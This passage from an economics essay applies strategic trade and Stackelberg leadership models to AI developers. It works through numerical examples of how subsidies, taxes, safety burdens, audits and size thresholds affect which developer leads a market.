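One reply is that governments meet repeatedly and can punish each other. Brander describes a model by David Collie in which governments set subsidies repeatedly and can keep to free trade if their countries are similar enough and they care enough about the future. In the running example, a government that breaks an agreement by paying 30 gains 200 in the first year. If the other government then responds and both pay 24 from then on, the government that broke the agreement loses 448 a year. Even a government that valued next year's money at only a third of this year's would keep to the agreement.

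Balboa and colleagues show that this remedy works only if the developers move simultaneously. If one moves first, its government does best by never subsidising, so that government can't credibly threaten to start. The follower's government can therefore keep subsidising without fear of punishment.

Importing countries may also respond. In another model by Collie, one government subsidises its exporter and the importing country then sets a tariff. The tariff offsets only part of the subsidy, but that is usually enough to remove the exporting country's reason to pay it. If both governments move at the same time, as in related work by Avinash Dixit, some subsidies remain. Brander doesn't think either timing is clearly more realistic, since governments can change their policies at any time.

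The two producing countries would do best by agreeing to tax their developers. With a tax of 30 per unit in both countries, each developer sells 30 units at a price of 60, and each country gains 1,800. Together the developers sell as much as a monopolist would. If the two governments instead required developers to spend the 30 per unit on safety, each developer would spend 900 on safety and keep 900. Each would make 700 less profit than in simultaneous play without any rule, so customers would pay for part of the safety spending through higher prices. But each government would still be tempted to relax its rule while the other kept to the agreement.

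### Who pays and who competes

A dollar of subsidy usually costs the economy more than a dollar, because the taxes that fund it discourage people from working, saving or investing. Brander cites a range of $1.17 to $1.56. Even at the lowest figure, the subsidy of 30 is a mistake, because it raises A's profit by 2,000 while the 1,800 that the government pays out costs the economy 2,106. The best subsidy is then just under 10, and the country gains about 32 instead of 200. If a dollar of subsidy costs the economy more than about $1.33, no subsidy is worth paying.

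Foreign shareholders weaken the case in the same way, since profits that go abroad don't benefit the country that pays the subsidy. In the running example, even a small subsidy loses money for the country once foreigners own more than a quarter of A. This objection is serious for AI companies with international investors. A safety requirement doesn't need a public subsidy, because the developer pays for it, but in a quantity market it pushes the developer in the wrong direction.

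The model also has only one developer in each country. If a country has several, a subsidy makes them compete harder against one another as well as against foreigners. Dixit analysed this in 1984. Suppose three home developers face one foreign developer in the quantity example. Without any policy, each of the four sells 24, and the three home developers earn 1,728 between them. A subsidy of 5 per unit reduces the country's gain to 1,638. A tax of 10 per unit raises it to 1,800, because it keeps the home developers from undercutting each other. With this demand curve and equal costs, a subsidy raises the country's gain only if the home developers don't outnumber the foreign ones.

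A country with many leading developers could therefore impose a per-unit burden on all of them at a lower cost than it might expect. If the 10 per unit goes on safety instead of to the treasury, the three home developers spend 600 in total, but their combined profits fall by only 528. The foreign developer gains from the rule, and the rule still has to be worth having for other reasons.

In a model by Dixit and Gene Grossman, several industries draw on the same fixed supply of scientists. A subsidy that helps one firm expand must take scientists away from another, so subsidising all of them equally achieves nothing. Brander points out that any other scarce input would have the same effect. Advanced chips are an obvious candidate in AI. But scientists can also move between countries. David Ulph and Alan Winters found that research subsidies are attractive because they draw scientists and engineers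 from abroad.

New developers may also enter the market. If they keep entering until no firm earns more than the normal return on investment, a subsidy has no profits to shift from one country to another. It may even attract too many firms, each producing too little to keep its costs down. Brander regards zero profit for every firm as an extreme case, because firms with lower costs can stay profitable even when the last entrant just breaks even. Leahy and Neary (2010), in *Oligopoly and Trade*, likewise argue that a few large firms dominate many industries and that models with an endless supply of small, identical firms fit those industries badly. The theory fits frontier AI better than most industries, because training the most capable models costs so much that there are few developers. Services built on freely available models are much easier to enter, so a subsidy there would probably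 shift little profit.

### What the government would need to know

Even in the simplest case, the government needs to know the demand curve and both developers' costs. If A has a cost of *c* per unit and B has a cost of *d*, the best subsidy in the quantity example is

30 − *c*/2 + *d*/4.

If A's cost is 20 and B's is zero, the right subsidy is 20. The subsidy should be larger when the home developer is more efficient, so the firms that need help least are the best ones to support. This gives A a reason to understate its costs to the government.

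Governments can get around part of this problem. In a model by Larry Qiu that Brander describes, the government offers a choice of subsidy schemes, and high-cost and low-cost firms choose different ones. If firms compete on quantity, this works as well as if the government had known their costs. The foreign firm also learns the home firm's costs from the scheme the home firm chooses. But Lael Brainard and David Martimort assume that the foreign firm already knows these costs and only the government doesn't. In their model, the government's ignorance weakens the subsidy as a commitment and makes the best subsidy smaller.

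Under either solution, the government still needs to know whether the firms compete on quantity or price, because that determines whether it should pay a subsidy or charge a tax. Researchers who have studied this in particular industries have usually found behaviour that fits neither model well. For AI, the answer may change over time, since developers that are short of computing capacity one year may have plenty the next.

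### Evidence from aircraft and memory chips

Economists have tested these ideas with calibrated models. They choose parameters that reproduce a real industry's prices and sales, then change the policy in the model. Large passenger aircraft are a natural test case because the market supports very few producers and European governments helped Airbus enter it.

In 1988, Richard Baldwin and Paul Krugman modeled the market for wide-bodied aircraft as one that could support at most two producers. They found that European support for Airbus made the United States worse off and benefited the rest of the world through lower prices. Europe gained if airlines responded weakly to prices, mostly because its own customers paid less, but lost if they responded strongly. The effects on customers, which Brander and Spencer's basic model leaves out, were larger than the effects on the firms' profits.

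Gernot Klepper's model of the aircraft industry was less favourable to Airbus. In his calibration, doubling total production could cut the cost of each aircraft by up to 20%. A new producer takes sales from the existing ones, so every producer builds fewer aircraft and learns less. Klepper found that Airbus's entry benefited customers by less than it cost producers.

In *Airbus versus Boeing revisited* (2004), Douglas Irwin and Nina Pavcnik estimated that aircraft prices rose by about 3.7% after the United States and the European Community agreed in 1992 to limit subsidies. A 5% increase in the producers' costs per aircraft would explain this rise. The price also rises in the two-government example when both subsidies end, from 24 to 40, although the change in the real market was far smaller. The estimate suggests that the subsidies affected pricing, as the theory requires, but it doesn't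 show that they made either producer a leader.

Baldwin and Krugman also modelled a case of protection instead of subsidies, the competition between American and Japanese producers of 16K memory chips from 1978 to 1983. Producers learned quickly, so a firm with large early sales soon had lower costs than its rivals. The Japanese market appeared to be largely closed to imports. In the model, Japanese firms would have been uncompetitive both in Japan and abroad without this protection.

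Here, a policy that only kept rivals out of the home market also made the protected firms stronger abroad. A tariff in the running example can't do this because costs there never change. Learning could matter in AI too, if serving more customers helps a developer improve its models or run them more cheaply. Baldwin and Krugman found that protection nonetheless cost Japan more than it gained. Their estimates cover one product over a few years and depend on their assumption about how an open market would have looked. They are better evidence that a government can change which firms win than that its country benefits.

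## Can required safety spending change which developer leads?

In the earlier example, a safety cost of 15 per unit on A alone gave A a follower's output without making B the leader, but the developers had to choose simultaneously. Suppose instead that either can commit early if it is willing to take the risk. The regulator uses a fixed rule, which it publishes before they act and doesn't revise afterwards, so both developers know what the rule will cost them when they decide whether to commit.

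### A burden that doesn't depend on output

Suppose the rule requires A to pay for an annual audit that costs 100 however much A sells. In the quantity example, A then earns 1,700 by leading, 1,500 in simultaneous play and 800 by following. Each figure is 100 lower than before, so A still wants to lead. The same holds if both developers pay for an audit, even if one audit costs more than the other.

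A lump-sum burden like this one matters only if it could drive a developer out of the market. If B commits to selling 100 units, A's best response is to sell 10 at a price of 10, which only just covers the audit, so A gains nothing by staying. If A leaves, B sells its 100 units at a price of 20 and earns 2,000, compared with 1,800 as an ordinary leader. An audit that costs about 6% of the profit A would earn in simultaneous play can therefore give B a reason to drive A out, if B can commit first. If neither developer can commit, A leaves only when the audit costs more than 1,600.

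### A burden on every unit

Now suppose A must run a safety check that costs 12 per unit sold, but B doesn't have to. A's best response falls to 54 − *b*/2, and B's doesn't change.

| | Leads | Simultaneous play | Follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sells | 48 | 32 | 21 |
| A earns | 1,152 | 1,024 | 441 |
| B sells | 66 | 44 | 36 |
| B earns | 2,178 | 1,936 | 1,296 |

Required safety spending lowers A's profit in every role and raises B's, but each developer still most prefers to lead, then to move simultaneously, then to follow. If they can only announce when they will move, both still choose to move early, so they still move simultaneously.

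The rule could matter more in the action-commitment game, where a developer moves early by fixing a quantity and either developer could end up leading. Van Damme and Hurkens used risk dominance to pick the lower-cost firm as leader in this game in *Endogenous Stackelberg Leadership* (1996; published in a journal in 1999). The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten had proposed risk dominance for cases where each player is unsure which of two equilibria the other has in mind.

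The idea is easiest to see if each developer can only wait or commit to its leader's quantity.

| | B commits to 66 | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A commits to 48** | A −288, B 396 | A 1,152, B 1,296 |
| **A waits** | A 441, B 2,178 | A 1,024, B 1,936 |

If both commit, the price falls to 6. A pays 12 for the check on each unit, so it loses money on every sale, while B still makes a profit. A also has less to gain from leading. Committing earns A 128 more than waiting if B waits, and 729 less if B commits too, so A should commit only if it thinks the chance of B committing is below about 15%. For B, the limit is about 21%. Without the rule, the limit was 18% for both.

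In a game this small, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the amounts that each developer would lose by departing from it alone. The product is 128 × 900, or 115,200, for the equilibrium led by A and 242 × 729, or 176,418, for the equilibrium led by B, so B leads.

This shortcut can give the wrong answer when firms have more than two choices, so van Damme and Hurkens also solved the full game, in which a firm may commit to any quantity. Their method first works out what a developer would do under every possible belief about its rival. With the burden of 12, B would commit to some quantity if it thought the chance of A committing was below about 37%, and would otherwise wait. A doesn't know what B believes and treats all of B's possible beliefs as equally likely, so it expects about a 37% chance that B will commit, and to about 57 units on average. By the same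 reasoning, B expects about a 21% chance that A will commit, and to about 43 units.

Given these expectations, A earns about 888 on average by waiting and 880 by committing, so it waits. B earns about 1,926 by committing and 1,840 by waiting, so it commits. Each developer then moves its expectations step by step towards the other's actual plan. This strengthens both plans, because waiting is safer for A when B is sure to commit, and B can commit more safely when A is sure to wait. They end with B selling 66 and A selling 21. With a small enough burden, both would at first lean towards committing, but A would give up first.

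Robson's 1990 model reaches the same answer without using risk dominance. As van Damme and Hurkens describe it, firms can move at many dates, but moving earlier costs more. The firm that gains more from leading instead of following becomes the leader. This gain is 882 for B and 711 for A, so B leads. B commits just early enough that A would have to spend more than 711 to commit first. Doing so costs B about 711 and leaves it with roughly 1,467, less than the 1,936 it would earn if both firms moved simultaneously.

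### How firm is the prediction?

Which firm leads depends on how many chances the firms have to commit. Van Damme and Hurkens found that the higher-cost firm leads if there are three periods instead of two. The lower-cost firm knows that it will lead later if nobody commits in the first period, so it waits, and its rival can then commit without risking a clash. With four periods, the lower-cost firm leads again. Van Damme and Hurkens took these reversals as a sign that a model with a fixed number of periods represents commitment badly. Developers can sign contracts in any month, so Robson's version is probably the better guide for them.

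Stackelberg expected the lower-cost firm to lead for a different reason. In a numerical example from 1934, he calculated that if an old-fashioned firm and a modern one both insisted on leading, the old-fashioned firm would lose 593.75 and the modern one 487.50. These losses include unavoidable fixed costs of 500 and 600 respectively. He thought the modern firm would win because it would lose less. On this argument, a lump-sum cost can change which firm leads, and an audit costing the modern firm more than 106.25 would reverse the prediction. Fixed costs don't affect risk dominance, because a firm pays them whether it commits or waits. Stackelberg's reasoning suits developers that might run out of money during a price war.

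The laboratory evidence counts against both arguments. In the experiment by Fonseca and colleagues, the low-cost firms seldom behaved like leaders, though their advantage was equivalent to 10 per unit in the running example, close to the burden of 12. Their behaviour did not move closer to the predicted outcome in later rounds. One firm moved before the other in 49% of markets, compared with 46.5% in the earlier experiment with identical firms.

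A larger gap may work better. *Risk dominance selects the leader* (Cabrales, García-Fontes and Motta, 2000) reports experiments with six two-choice games based on a market in which firms choose product quality and then prices. The leader in these games is the firm with the higher quality and profit rather than the one that moves first, but the players face the same problem of settling who takes the better role. Players chose the actions leading to the risk-dominant equilibrium more often than the alternatives. The difference was large when their positions were very unequal and slight when they were similar.

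In the running example, where the burden on A is 12 per unit, the product of losses for the equilibrium led by B is about 1.5 times the product for the one led by A. That ratio was 1.3 in the mildest of the unequal games and about 8 in the most unequal one. For the ratio to reach 8, the burden on A would have to be about 40 per unit, and A would then sell nothing as a follower. A moderate safety cost would therefore make B somewhat more likely to lead, but far from certain to.

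Unequal costs may affect how hard the developers compete more reliably than they affect which one leads. In the experiments in *Cournot meets Bayes-Nash* (2024), identical players who knew each other's costs partly colluded by restricting output. When their costs differed at all, average quantities were very close to those predicted for simultaneous moves. A cost imposed on only one of two identical developers might therefore end tacit collusion between them without making either one the leader.

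### When does the burden change the leader?

If risk dominance determines the leader, a safety rule changes who leads only if it changes which developer has the lower cost per unit. Suppose B's production cost is 5 per unit and A's is still zero, so A leads before the rule. The table shows what happens as the regulator raises the per-unit burden on A alone.

| Burden on A | Leader | A sells | B sells | A earns | B earns | A spends on safety |
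|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 62.5 | 26.25 | 1,953 | 689 | 0 |
| 4 | A | 58.5 | 28.25 | 1,711 | 798 | 234 |
| 6 | B | 28 | 58 | 784 | 1,682 | 168 |
| 12 | B | 23.5 | 61 | 552 | 1,861 | 282 |

A burden of 4 narrows developer A's cost advantage but leaves A in the lead. A burden of 6 makes A the higher-cost developer, and the other developer takes the lead. At a burden of 12, A earns 1,401 less than without the rule. If A could lead while bearing the full burden, it would still earn 1,275, so about half of the loss comes from the cost itself and the other half from losing the lead.

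Around the switching point, a small change in the rule has a large effect on both developers. Raising the burden from 4 to 6 costs A 927 and gains B 884, so both have good reason to lobby over the details. The stricter rule also reduces A's total safety spending from 234 to 168, because A's output falls by more than half. Two thirds of the market then buys from B, which the rule doesn't cover.

An equal burden on both developers doesn't change which one leads. If each must spend 12 per unit, A's cost is 12 and B's is 17, so A's cost is still 5 lower and A still leads. If the developers start out identical, an equal burden keeps them identical, and risk dominance favours neither as leader. In that case, even a tiny burden on A alone makes B the predicted leader.

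### Unequal burdens in AI

Van Damme and Hurkens modelled neither AI nor safety, so applying their result to AI is an inference. If the result carries over, the effect of a safety rule on which developer leads may depend on whether it raises one developer's cost of serving each customer more than the other's, and whether that difference is bigger than the existing gap between their costs.

Rules that apply only above a certain size, as some current AI laws do, put the burden on the larger developer. If that developer is larger because its costs are lower, such rules work against the firm that would otherwise lead. But much of what they require, such as publishing a safety plan or reporting incidents, costs about the same however many customers the developer serves. These requirements are closer to lump-sum costs and shouldn't change which developer leads. A requirement to monitor every conversation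 is more likely to change the leader, because its cost grows with use.

The same safety rule can cost some developers more than others. Suppose A's other costs are 0 per unit and B's are 5, but A is new to safety work and must spend 12 per unit to meet a standard that the more experienced B can meet for 4. A's total cost is then 12 and B's is 9, so the predicted leader changes from A to B. Experience could also matter if customers value safety as a form of quality. In the model by Cabrales and colleagues, risk dominance always predicts that the firm that can improve quality more cheaply will have the better product. If its rival's costs of quality are more than about 1.59 times as high, there is no equilibrium in which the rival has the better product. In another version, both firms have the same technology but one inherits a better product, and risk dominance predicts that it will stay ahead.

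The cost of quality in that model doesn't depend on output, but it still affects which firm leads. Similarly, a safety cost that stays the same however much a developer sells can still change how safe the developer chooses to make its product. The audit in the earlier example was harmless partly because A couldn't change the audit's cost by choosing a different level of safety.

Jurisdiction can also make burdens unequal. If a rule applies only to developers based in a country, it doesn't bind their foreign competitors, and the domestic developers could lose the lead abroad. A rule for every developer that sells in the country applies to foreign and domestic developers alike, at least for sales there.

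Finally, the date a safety requirement takes effect may matter. Van Damme and Hurkens describe a model by Pal in which production costs differ between two periods. If production is cheaper in the first period, both firms produce then, in the quantities they would choose if they had to move simultaneously. If it is slightly cheaper in the second, either firm may lead. A safety requirement that starts next year and exempts service sold under existing contracts makes early commitments cheaper. By Pal's reasoning, it could prompt both developers to commit early, so neither would lead.

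### When following is the better role

In the price example, both developers would rather follow, so the leader is the one that stops waiting first. Van Damme and Hurkens found that this is again the lower-cost firm. Each firm initially expects the other to commit, so both want to wait. As each becomes more convinced that the other is also waiting, committing becomes more attractive than waiting. The lower-cost firm switches first because it has less to gain from following.

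With a burden of 12 on A in the price example, A earns 2,470 by following and 2,377 by leading, while B earns 3,564 and 3,477. A therefore gains about 93 by following instead of leading, and B gains about 87, so A waits longer and B leads. If a safety rule makes a developer lose the lead in a price market, the developer moves into the more profitable role, which partly offsets the burden, whereas in a quantity market losing the lead adds to the harm.

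A small burden can even raise the burdened developer's profit. When costs are identical, van Damme and Hurkens expect the two developers to set their prices simultaneously, which earns each of them 3,200 in the price example. If A bears a burden of 1 per unit, B leads with a price of 43 and A follows at 41.25. A then spends about 80 on safety and still earns 3,240, while B earns 3,236. Customers pay for the safety spending and for both increases in profit. A gains from the rule as long as the burden is below about 1.5 per unit. The gain arises only because the burden settles who goes first, so it disappears if the developers would have settled that anyway.

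In the full game, the lower-cost firm leads because a firm can commit to a safer price between the follower's and the leader's. The shortcut of multiplying losses fails here because it ignores those prices. If each firm could only wait or commit to its full leader's price, the higher-cost firm would lead. *Second-mover advantage and price leadership in Bertrand duopoly* (2006) also finds that the lower-cost firm leads in a linear model, and that a firm with a large enough cost advantage is better off leading than following.

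Fonseca tested the prediction for prices with a cost gap equivalent to 18 per unit in the price example.

| | Random opponents | Same opponent throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Low-cost firm led | 23% | 44% |
| High-cost firm led | 10% | 5% |
| Both set prices early | 6% | 8% |
| Both waited | 61% | 43% |

When one firm led, it was usually the predicted one. This was especially true among players who kept the same opponent, although that result comes from only six pairs. Both firms waited so often that a regulator could not count on an unequal burden to produce a price leader.

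### Limiting what a rival can sell

A regulator can also influence which firm leads without changing any firm's costs. For example, a voluntary export restraint, under which a foreign firm agrees to cap its exports, can make the home firm a price leader. Balboa and colleagues credit this result to Harris in 1985 and Krishna in 1989.

The price example shows why a cap makes leading more attractive. Suppose A and B both sell in A's home market, and the government caps B's sales at 80, the amount B already sells. The cap doesn't reduce B's current sales, but it stops B from taking the customers who leave if A raises its price above 40. B then does best by raising its own price until customers want exactly 80 units from it. When A raises its price by 4, B now raises its own by 2, instead of by 1 as it would without the cap.

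If A sets its price first, it charges about 46.67 and B charges 43.33. A earns 3,267 and B earns 3,467, compared with 3,200 each when they set prices simultaneously. A now gains 67 by leading, up from only 14 without the cap. A would still earn more if B led (3,315), but the advantage of following over leading has halved. B would earn about 250 less by leading than by following, so it prefers to wait for A.

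*Trade Restrictions as Facilitating Practices* finds the same pattern more generally. Quantity limits that aren't too severe raise prices and both firms' profits, and are unlikely to benefit the importing country. Tariffs work differently, because a tariff that left B's sales at 80 would have to be zero and change nothing. Krishna found that the foreign firm would prefer an export restraint to a tariff with the same effect on imports, even if it got the tariff revenue back. She suggested that the restraints on Japanese cars may have served both Japanese and American carmakers at the expense of the United States as a whole.

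These results depend on the products being substitutes. According to *What Do Voluntary Export Restraints Do?*, a restraint set at the existing level of trade has no effect if the products are complements, like a language model and an application that runs on it. For competing models, a safety rule could resemble an export restraint if it capped how many customers a foreign developer may serve until its model passes a review. This comparison is again an inference, but it suggests that the foreign developer might not object to the cap.

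### Letting the regulator choose

The most direct way to decide who moves first is to license one developer before the other. *Investment under uncertainty, competition and regulation* (Nguyen Huu, 2018) models two identical firms that can each pay to enter a new market whose profitability varies randomly. If only one firm wants to enter, it does so. If both apply at the same moment, a regulator admits one, the other or both, with probabilities the firms know in advance. Earlier models often settled such ties by tossing a coin. Grenadier justified this for property development by noting that a project needs local government approval, which may depend on who is first in line or on arbitrary considerations.

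In Nguyen Huu's numerical example, entry costs 10. If both A and B apply, the regulator admits only A with a probability of 50%, only B with 20% and both with 30%. When the profit per unit sold is 0.6, entering first is worth about 5.9 and following later is worth 2.1, while each loses 2.1 if they enter together. A can therefore expect about 2.7 if both apply, and B about 1.6. Because B would get 2.1 by waiting to follow, the regulator's known preference for A is enough to make A apply alone and lead, without the regulator having to choose between them.

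The regulator's preference between the firms doesn't always matter. When the profit per unit is below about 0.37, neither firm wants to enter. Between 0.37 and 0.53, each firm applies with some probability, and both expect the same profit despite the regulator's bias. Above 0.72, both firms want to be first enough to apply, and the regulator decides between them. Above 1.83, a second entrant no longer gains by waiting, so the order hardly matters.

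If the regulator never admits both firms at once, even an applicant with a poor chance of winning loses nothing by applying, because the loser can still follow later. If the regulator always chooses A in a tie, B gets the value of following. B would do no better if the regulator admitted both applicants, because the risk of entering together would reduce each firm's expected payoff to that same value. At a profit of 0.6 per unit, the regulator's favour is worth about 3.8 to A. A licensing authority could use this advantage to reward the developer with the better safety record, although in Nguyen Huu's model the regulator chooses at random and firms cannot improve their chances.

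## What if developers choose their roles before the rule is set?

Under a fixed rule, a developer knows what the rule will require before it decides whether to commit. But governments often wait to see which company is ahead before they write or revise the rules, and legislators have already postponed some AI laws. A responsive rule is a policy that a government sets or revises after developers have chosen their roles. A developer that expects such a rule will choose its role partly based on how it expects the government to respond.

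Balboa and colleagues studied this problem in Brander and Spencer's setting, where two firms from different countries sell in a third country. The firms' roles are fixed first, and then the two governments choose their subsidies at the same time. Finally, the firms choose quantities, in sequence if one of them leads and simultaneously if neither does. Their products differ at least slightly, and the identical products of the running example are the model's limiting case.

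In this order, a firm must take the leader's role before it picks a quantity. Balboa and colleagues suggest that a firm could do this by building a research laboratory, if its rival would then prefer to wait and copy the improvements.

### Why a leader gets no subsidy

Suppose A leads in the quantity example, and the governments pay A an amount *s* and B an amount *t* for each unit sold. B's best response is 60 + *t*/2 − *a*/2. A foresees this and sells 60 − *t*/2 + *s*. A's country then gains

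((60 − *t*/2)² − *s*²)/2.

As in the earlier case without a subsidy for B, any subsidy for A or tax on A lowers this gain, so A's government does best by setting *s* to zero.

A has already chosen its output with B's response in mind, so a subsidy would only push A's output past the best quantity. Balboa and colleagues show that this holds for almost any demand and cost curves, whether the firms choose prices or quantities.

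B's government is in a different position. With no subsidy for A, A sells 60 − *t*/2, B sells 30 + 3*t*/4, and the price is 30 − *t*/4. B's country therefore gains

(30 + 3*t*/4) × (30 − *t*/4),

which is highest at a subsidy of 40. B then sells 60, A sells 40, and the price is 20. B sells as much as an ordinary leader even though it chooses last, because its government acted before A did. A can see that B will now respond with a larger output, so it cuts its own from 60 to 40.

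A earns 800. B earns 3,600, of which 2,400 is subsidy, so B's country gains 1,200, compared with 900 without a subsidy.

### Why a developer would decline to lead

If neither developer leads, both governments pay 24, as in the earlier example with two governments, and each developer earns 2,304. A developer earns 800 by leading, 2,304 in simultaneous play and 3,600 by following. Without any policy, the figures are 1,800, 1,600 and 900. Responsive subsidies therefore reverse the developer's ranking of the roles. They also make the choice of role matter more, since a developer now earns 1,504 less by leading than in simultaneous play, whereas without subsidies it earns only 200 more.

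Each government, like its developer, prefers that the developer follow. A country gains 1,200 if its developer follows, 1,152 if the developers move simultaneously and 800 if its developer leads. But the governments disagree about whether to have subsidies. Without them, the leader's country would gain 1,800 instead of 800, while the follower's country would gain 900 instead of 1,200. Balboa and colleagues expect that a government whose firms often lead will praise free trade at home and have little success in stopping other governments from subsidising.

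They find one way to support an agreement. Suppose A and B compete in two separate markets, with A leading in one and B in the other. Each country gains 2,700 in total without subsidies and 2,000 with them. If one government breaks the agreement, the other can respond in the market where its own firm follows. This works only if each firm leads in one market and follows in the other.

Balboa and colleagues then let one firm, which they imagine was the first to think of selling the product in the third country, decide whether to lead. It declines because it would earn more that way. If it leads, it expects to earn 800. If it declines, the firms choose at the same time, and the governments can keep to an agreement not to subsidise because both would lose from a subsidy race. The firm then earns 1,600, or 2,304 if the agreement fails.

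Suppose both developers can choose whether to go early or wait, as in the announcement game. Whatever its rival does, each developer does better by going early without policy and by waiting with responsive subsidies. With the subsidies, if B goes early, A earns 3,600 by waiting and 2,304 by going early too. If B waits, A earns 2,304 by waiting and 800 by going early. Neither developer leads in either case, because both go early without the subsidies and both wait with them. Someone who saw only that neither led might conclude that the policy had made no difference.

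The result also depends on the leader having taken its role but not yet fixed its scale. If A has already bound itself to sell 60, B's government can't make A cut back. B would sell 30 without a subsidy, which is also best for B's country, so its government pays nothing and A earns the full 1,800. A developer with an unbreakable contract is therefore much safer from a responsive subsidy than one known only as the market leader. It might still prefer to wait if it expected both developers to receive subsidies under simultaneous play, since it would then earn 2,304.

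### The opposite result for prices

When firms compete on price, the governments use taxes instead of subsidies. The leader's government again does nothing, while the follower's government charges a tax. If the firms choose simultaneously, both governments charge a tax.

In the price example, the best tax in simultaneous play is about 5.45 per unit, and each developer earns about 2,916. If A leads, A pays no tax and B pays about 5.85 per unit. A then earns about 3,341 and B about 2,888. Leading is now the most profitable role and following the least profitable. The leader gains because its rival's tax keeps both prices higher, and only the rival pays it.

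A firm with the option to lead therefore takes it, and Balboa and colleagues conclude that price competition produces a leader when the products are substitutes. But their game gives only one firm that option. If both developers could announce when they will move, each would do better by going early whatever the other did, so neither would lead. A developer gains only about 28 by going early if its rival also does, so this prediction is weaker than the one for quantities.

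The direction of the effect therefore depends on how the developers compete. Responsive subsidies discourage firms from leading when they compete on quantity, while responsive taxes encourage each firm to seek leadership when they compete on price.

### What happens if the governments go first

Subsidies and taxes change profits even when governments set them before developers choose their roles, so it isn't yet clear whether the policies themselves or their timing causes the reversal. One way to find out is to keep the same payments but set them before that choice.

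Suppose both governments commit to a subsidy of 24 per unit, whatever the developers do. If A leads, it sells 72, B sells 36 and the price is 12. Including the subsidy, A earns 2,592 and B earns 1,296. If they move simultaneously, each still earns 2,304. A developer would again most prefer to lead and least prefer to follow. The same test works when developers compete on price, with both taxes fixed at 5.45.

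| Developer's profit | Leads | Simultaneous play | Follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity, no policy | 1,800 | 1,600 | 900 |
| Quantity, responsive subsidies | 800 | 2,304 | 3,600 |
| Quantity, both subsidies fixed at 24 | 2,592 | 2,304 | 1,296 |
| Price, no policy | 3,214 | 3,200 | 3,315 |
| Price, responsive taxes | 3,341 | 2,916 | 2,888 |
| Price, both taxes fixed at 5.45 | 2,929 | 2,916 | 3,021 |

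The two fixed subsidies have the same effect as raising the demand curve from 120 minus total output to 144 minus total output. This multiplies every profit by 1.44, so it can't change their ranking.

The result is the same with unequal subsidies. Suppose the governments fix the payments at nothing for A and 40 for B, the levels that left A with 800 as leader. A now earns 800 by leading, about 711 in simultaneous play and 100 by following, so leading is its best role even with these subsidies. Leading was unattractive before because A would have lost its subsidy of 24 and B's would have risen from 24 to 40.

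The reversal therefore comes from rules that are set in response to developers' roles. If the government commits to a subsidy before developers choose their roles, the subsidy may make a developer richer or poorer, but in this example it doesn't change which role the developer prefers.

### Does this apply to safety rules?

Safety regulators seldom pay developers to sell more, so the numbers above don't carry over directly, but the mechanism doesn't need a subsidy. When A had to pay for the safety check, which costs 12 per unit, in every role, it still wanted to lead. If the regulator instead waits and imposes the check only on a developer that has taken the lead, A still earns 1,152 by leading but would earn 1,600 in simultaneous play, so it no longer wants to lead.

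A much lighter check would be enough, because any cost above about 3.4 per unit, imposed only on leaders, makes leading less profitable than simultaneous play. Above 20 per unit, the reversal is complete because a developer would also rather follow than play simultaneously.

Whether a government would impose such a rule depends on what it wants. Suppose each unit A sells causes 24 of harm in A's own country, and only A's government acts. If the government counts both the harm and A's profit, it should charge A 24 per unit when A leads but only 6 when the developers choose simultaneously. It charges less in the second case because it also wants A to take sales from B. A sells 36 units either way, but it earns 648 by leading and 1,296 in simultaneous play, so it does better by leaving the commitment to its government.

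A regulator concerned only with harm would charge 24 in both cases. A would then earn 648 by leading and 576 in simultaneous play, so it would want to lead. The argument therefore applies best where a government combines safety with industrial policy and is willing to be lenient with a developer that seems to be behind, and it applies poorly to an independent safety agency with no interest in national market share.

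It also fits poorly where one regulator covers both developers. In Balboa and colleagues, the follower receives a subsidy because its government wants to take profit from a foreign firm, but a regulator responsible for both firms doesn't have that motive. A responsive regulator would also have to know which developer was leading, and it couldn't tell that from size alone.

A rule can depend on a developer's role even if the regulator publishes it well in advance. Suppose the check of 12 per unit applies only to developers that sell more than 50. A leader would then commit to 50 instead of 60, avoid the check and earn 1,750. With the threshold at 40, a leader would do best to commit to 40 and earn 1,600, the same as in simultaneous play. Neither threshold affects developers that choose simultaneously, since each sells only 40. A size threshold can therefore remove the reward for leading even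 if the regulator never revises the rule, so regulators who want to leave roles alone should consider the threshold's level as well as the timing of the announcement.

### Committing or waiting when demand is uncertain

A developer that is unsure of demand has another reason not to commit, because it may commit to the wrong scale.

Suppose the price is 120 plus or minus some amount *v*, minus total output, and that the two are equally likely. A developer that commits must do so before it learns which demand it faces, while one that waits can adjust. If A commits and B waits, A earns 1,800 on average, the same as without uncertainty. If both wait, each earns

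1,600 + *v*²/9

on average, because it can sell more when demand is high and less when demand is low. If B is going to wait, A should therefore commit only if *v* is below about 42.

A safety cost lowers this limit, even under a fixed rule, because it reduces the profit from leading but not the value of flexibility. If A alone must pay 12 per unit, it should commit only if *v* is below about 34. If both developers must pay it, the limit is about 38. When costs and demand were certain, an equal cost for identical developers did not affect whether either wanted to lead, but when demand is uncertain, it can make both prefer to wait.

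*Rivalry in uncertain export markets* (Dewit and Leahy, 2004) examines the same choice in a richer model. A home firm and a foreign firm sell in a third country, and each can invest in equipment that lowers its production cost. A firm that invests early spends more than it needs to, because its lower costs will make its rival sell less. A firm that waits learns how strong demand is before choosing how much to invest, so it invests the right amount. The home government sets an export subsidy before either firm decides when to invest.

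This government wants both firms to wait. Its own firm doesn't need to commit, because the subsidy already makes the rival sell less, and waiting lets the home firm respond to demand and avoid wasteful investment. The government wants the foreign firm to wait because early investment by that firm takes sales from the home firm. The government can influence both decisions, since a higher subsidy makes early investment more attractive to the home firm and less attractive to the foreign one.

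If the firms start with equal costs, the best policy changes as uncertainty grows:

- When demand is almost certain, both firms invest early and the government accepts this.
- With a little more uncertainty, it raises the subsidy just enough to make the foreign firm wait, while the home firm invests early.
- At middling levels, the foreign firm waits without any extra subsidy, and the home firm still invests early.
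- At higher levels, the government cuts the subsidy so that the home firm waits too.
- When demand is very uncertain, both firms wait anyway and the government has no need to distort the subsidy.

Over part of this range, the subsidy determines which firm commits first. Dewit and Leahy (2001), in *Rivalry in Uncertain Export Markets*, a longer version of the same work, find that without policy, identical firms either both invest early or both wait. With a subsidy fixed in advance, the home firm may be the only one to invest early. A fixed rule can therefore change which firm leads in this model by changing how each firm weighs commitment against flexibility, even though it couldn't reverse a developer's role preference in the quantity example.

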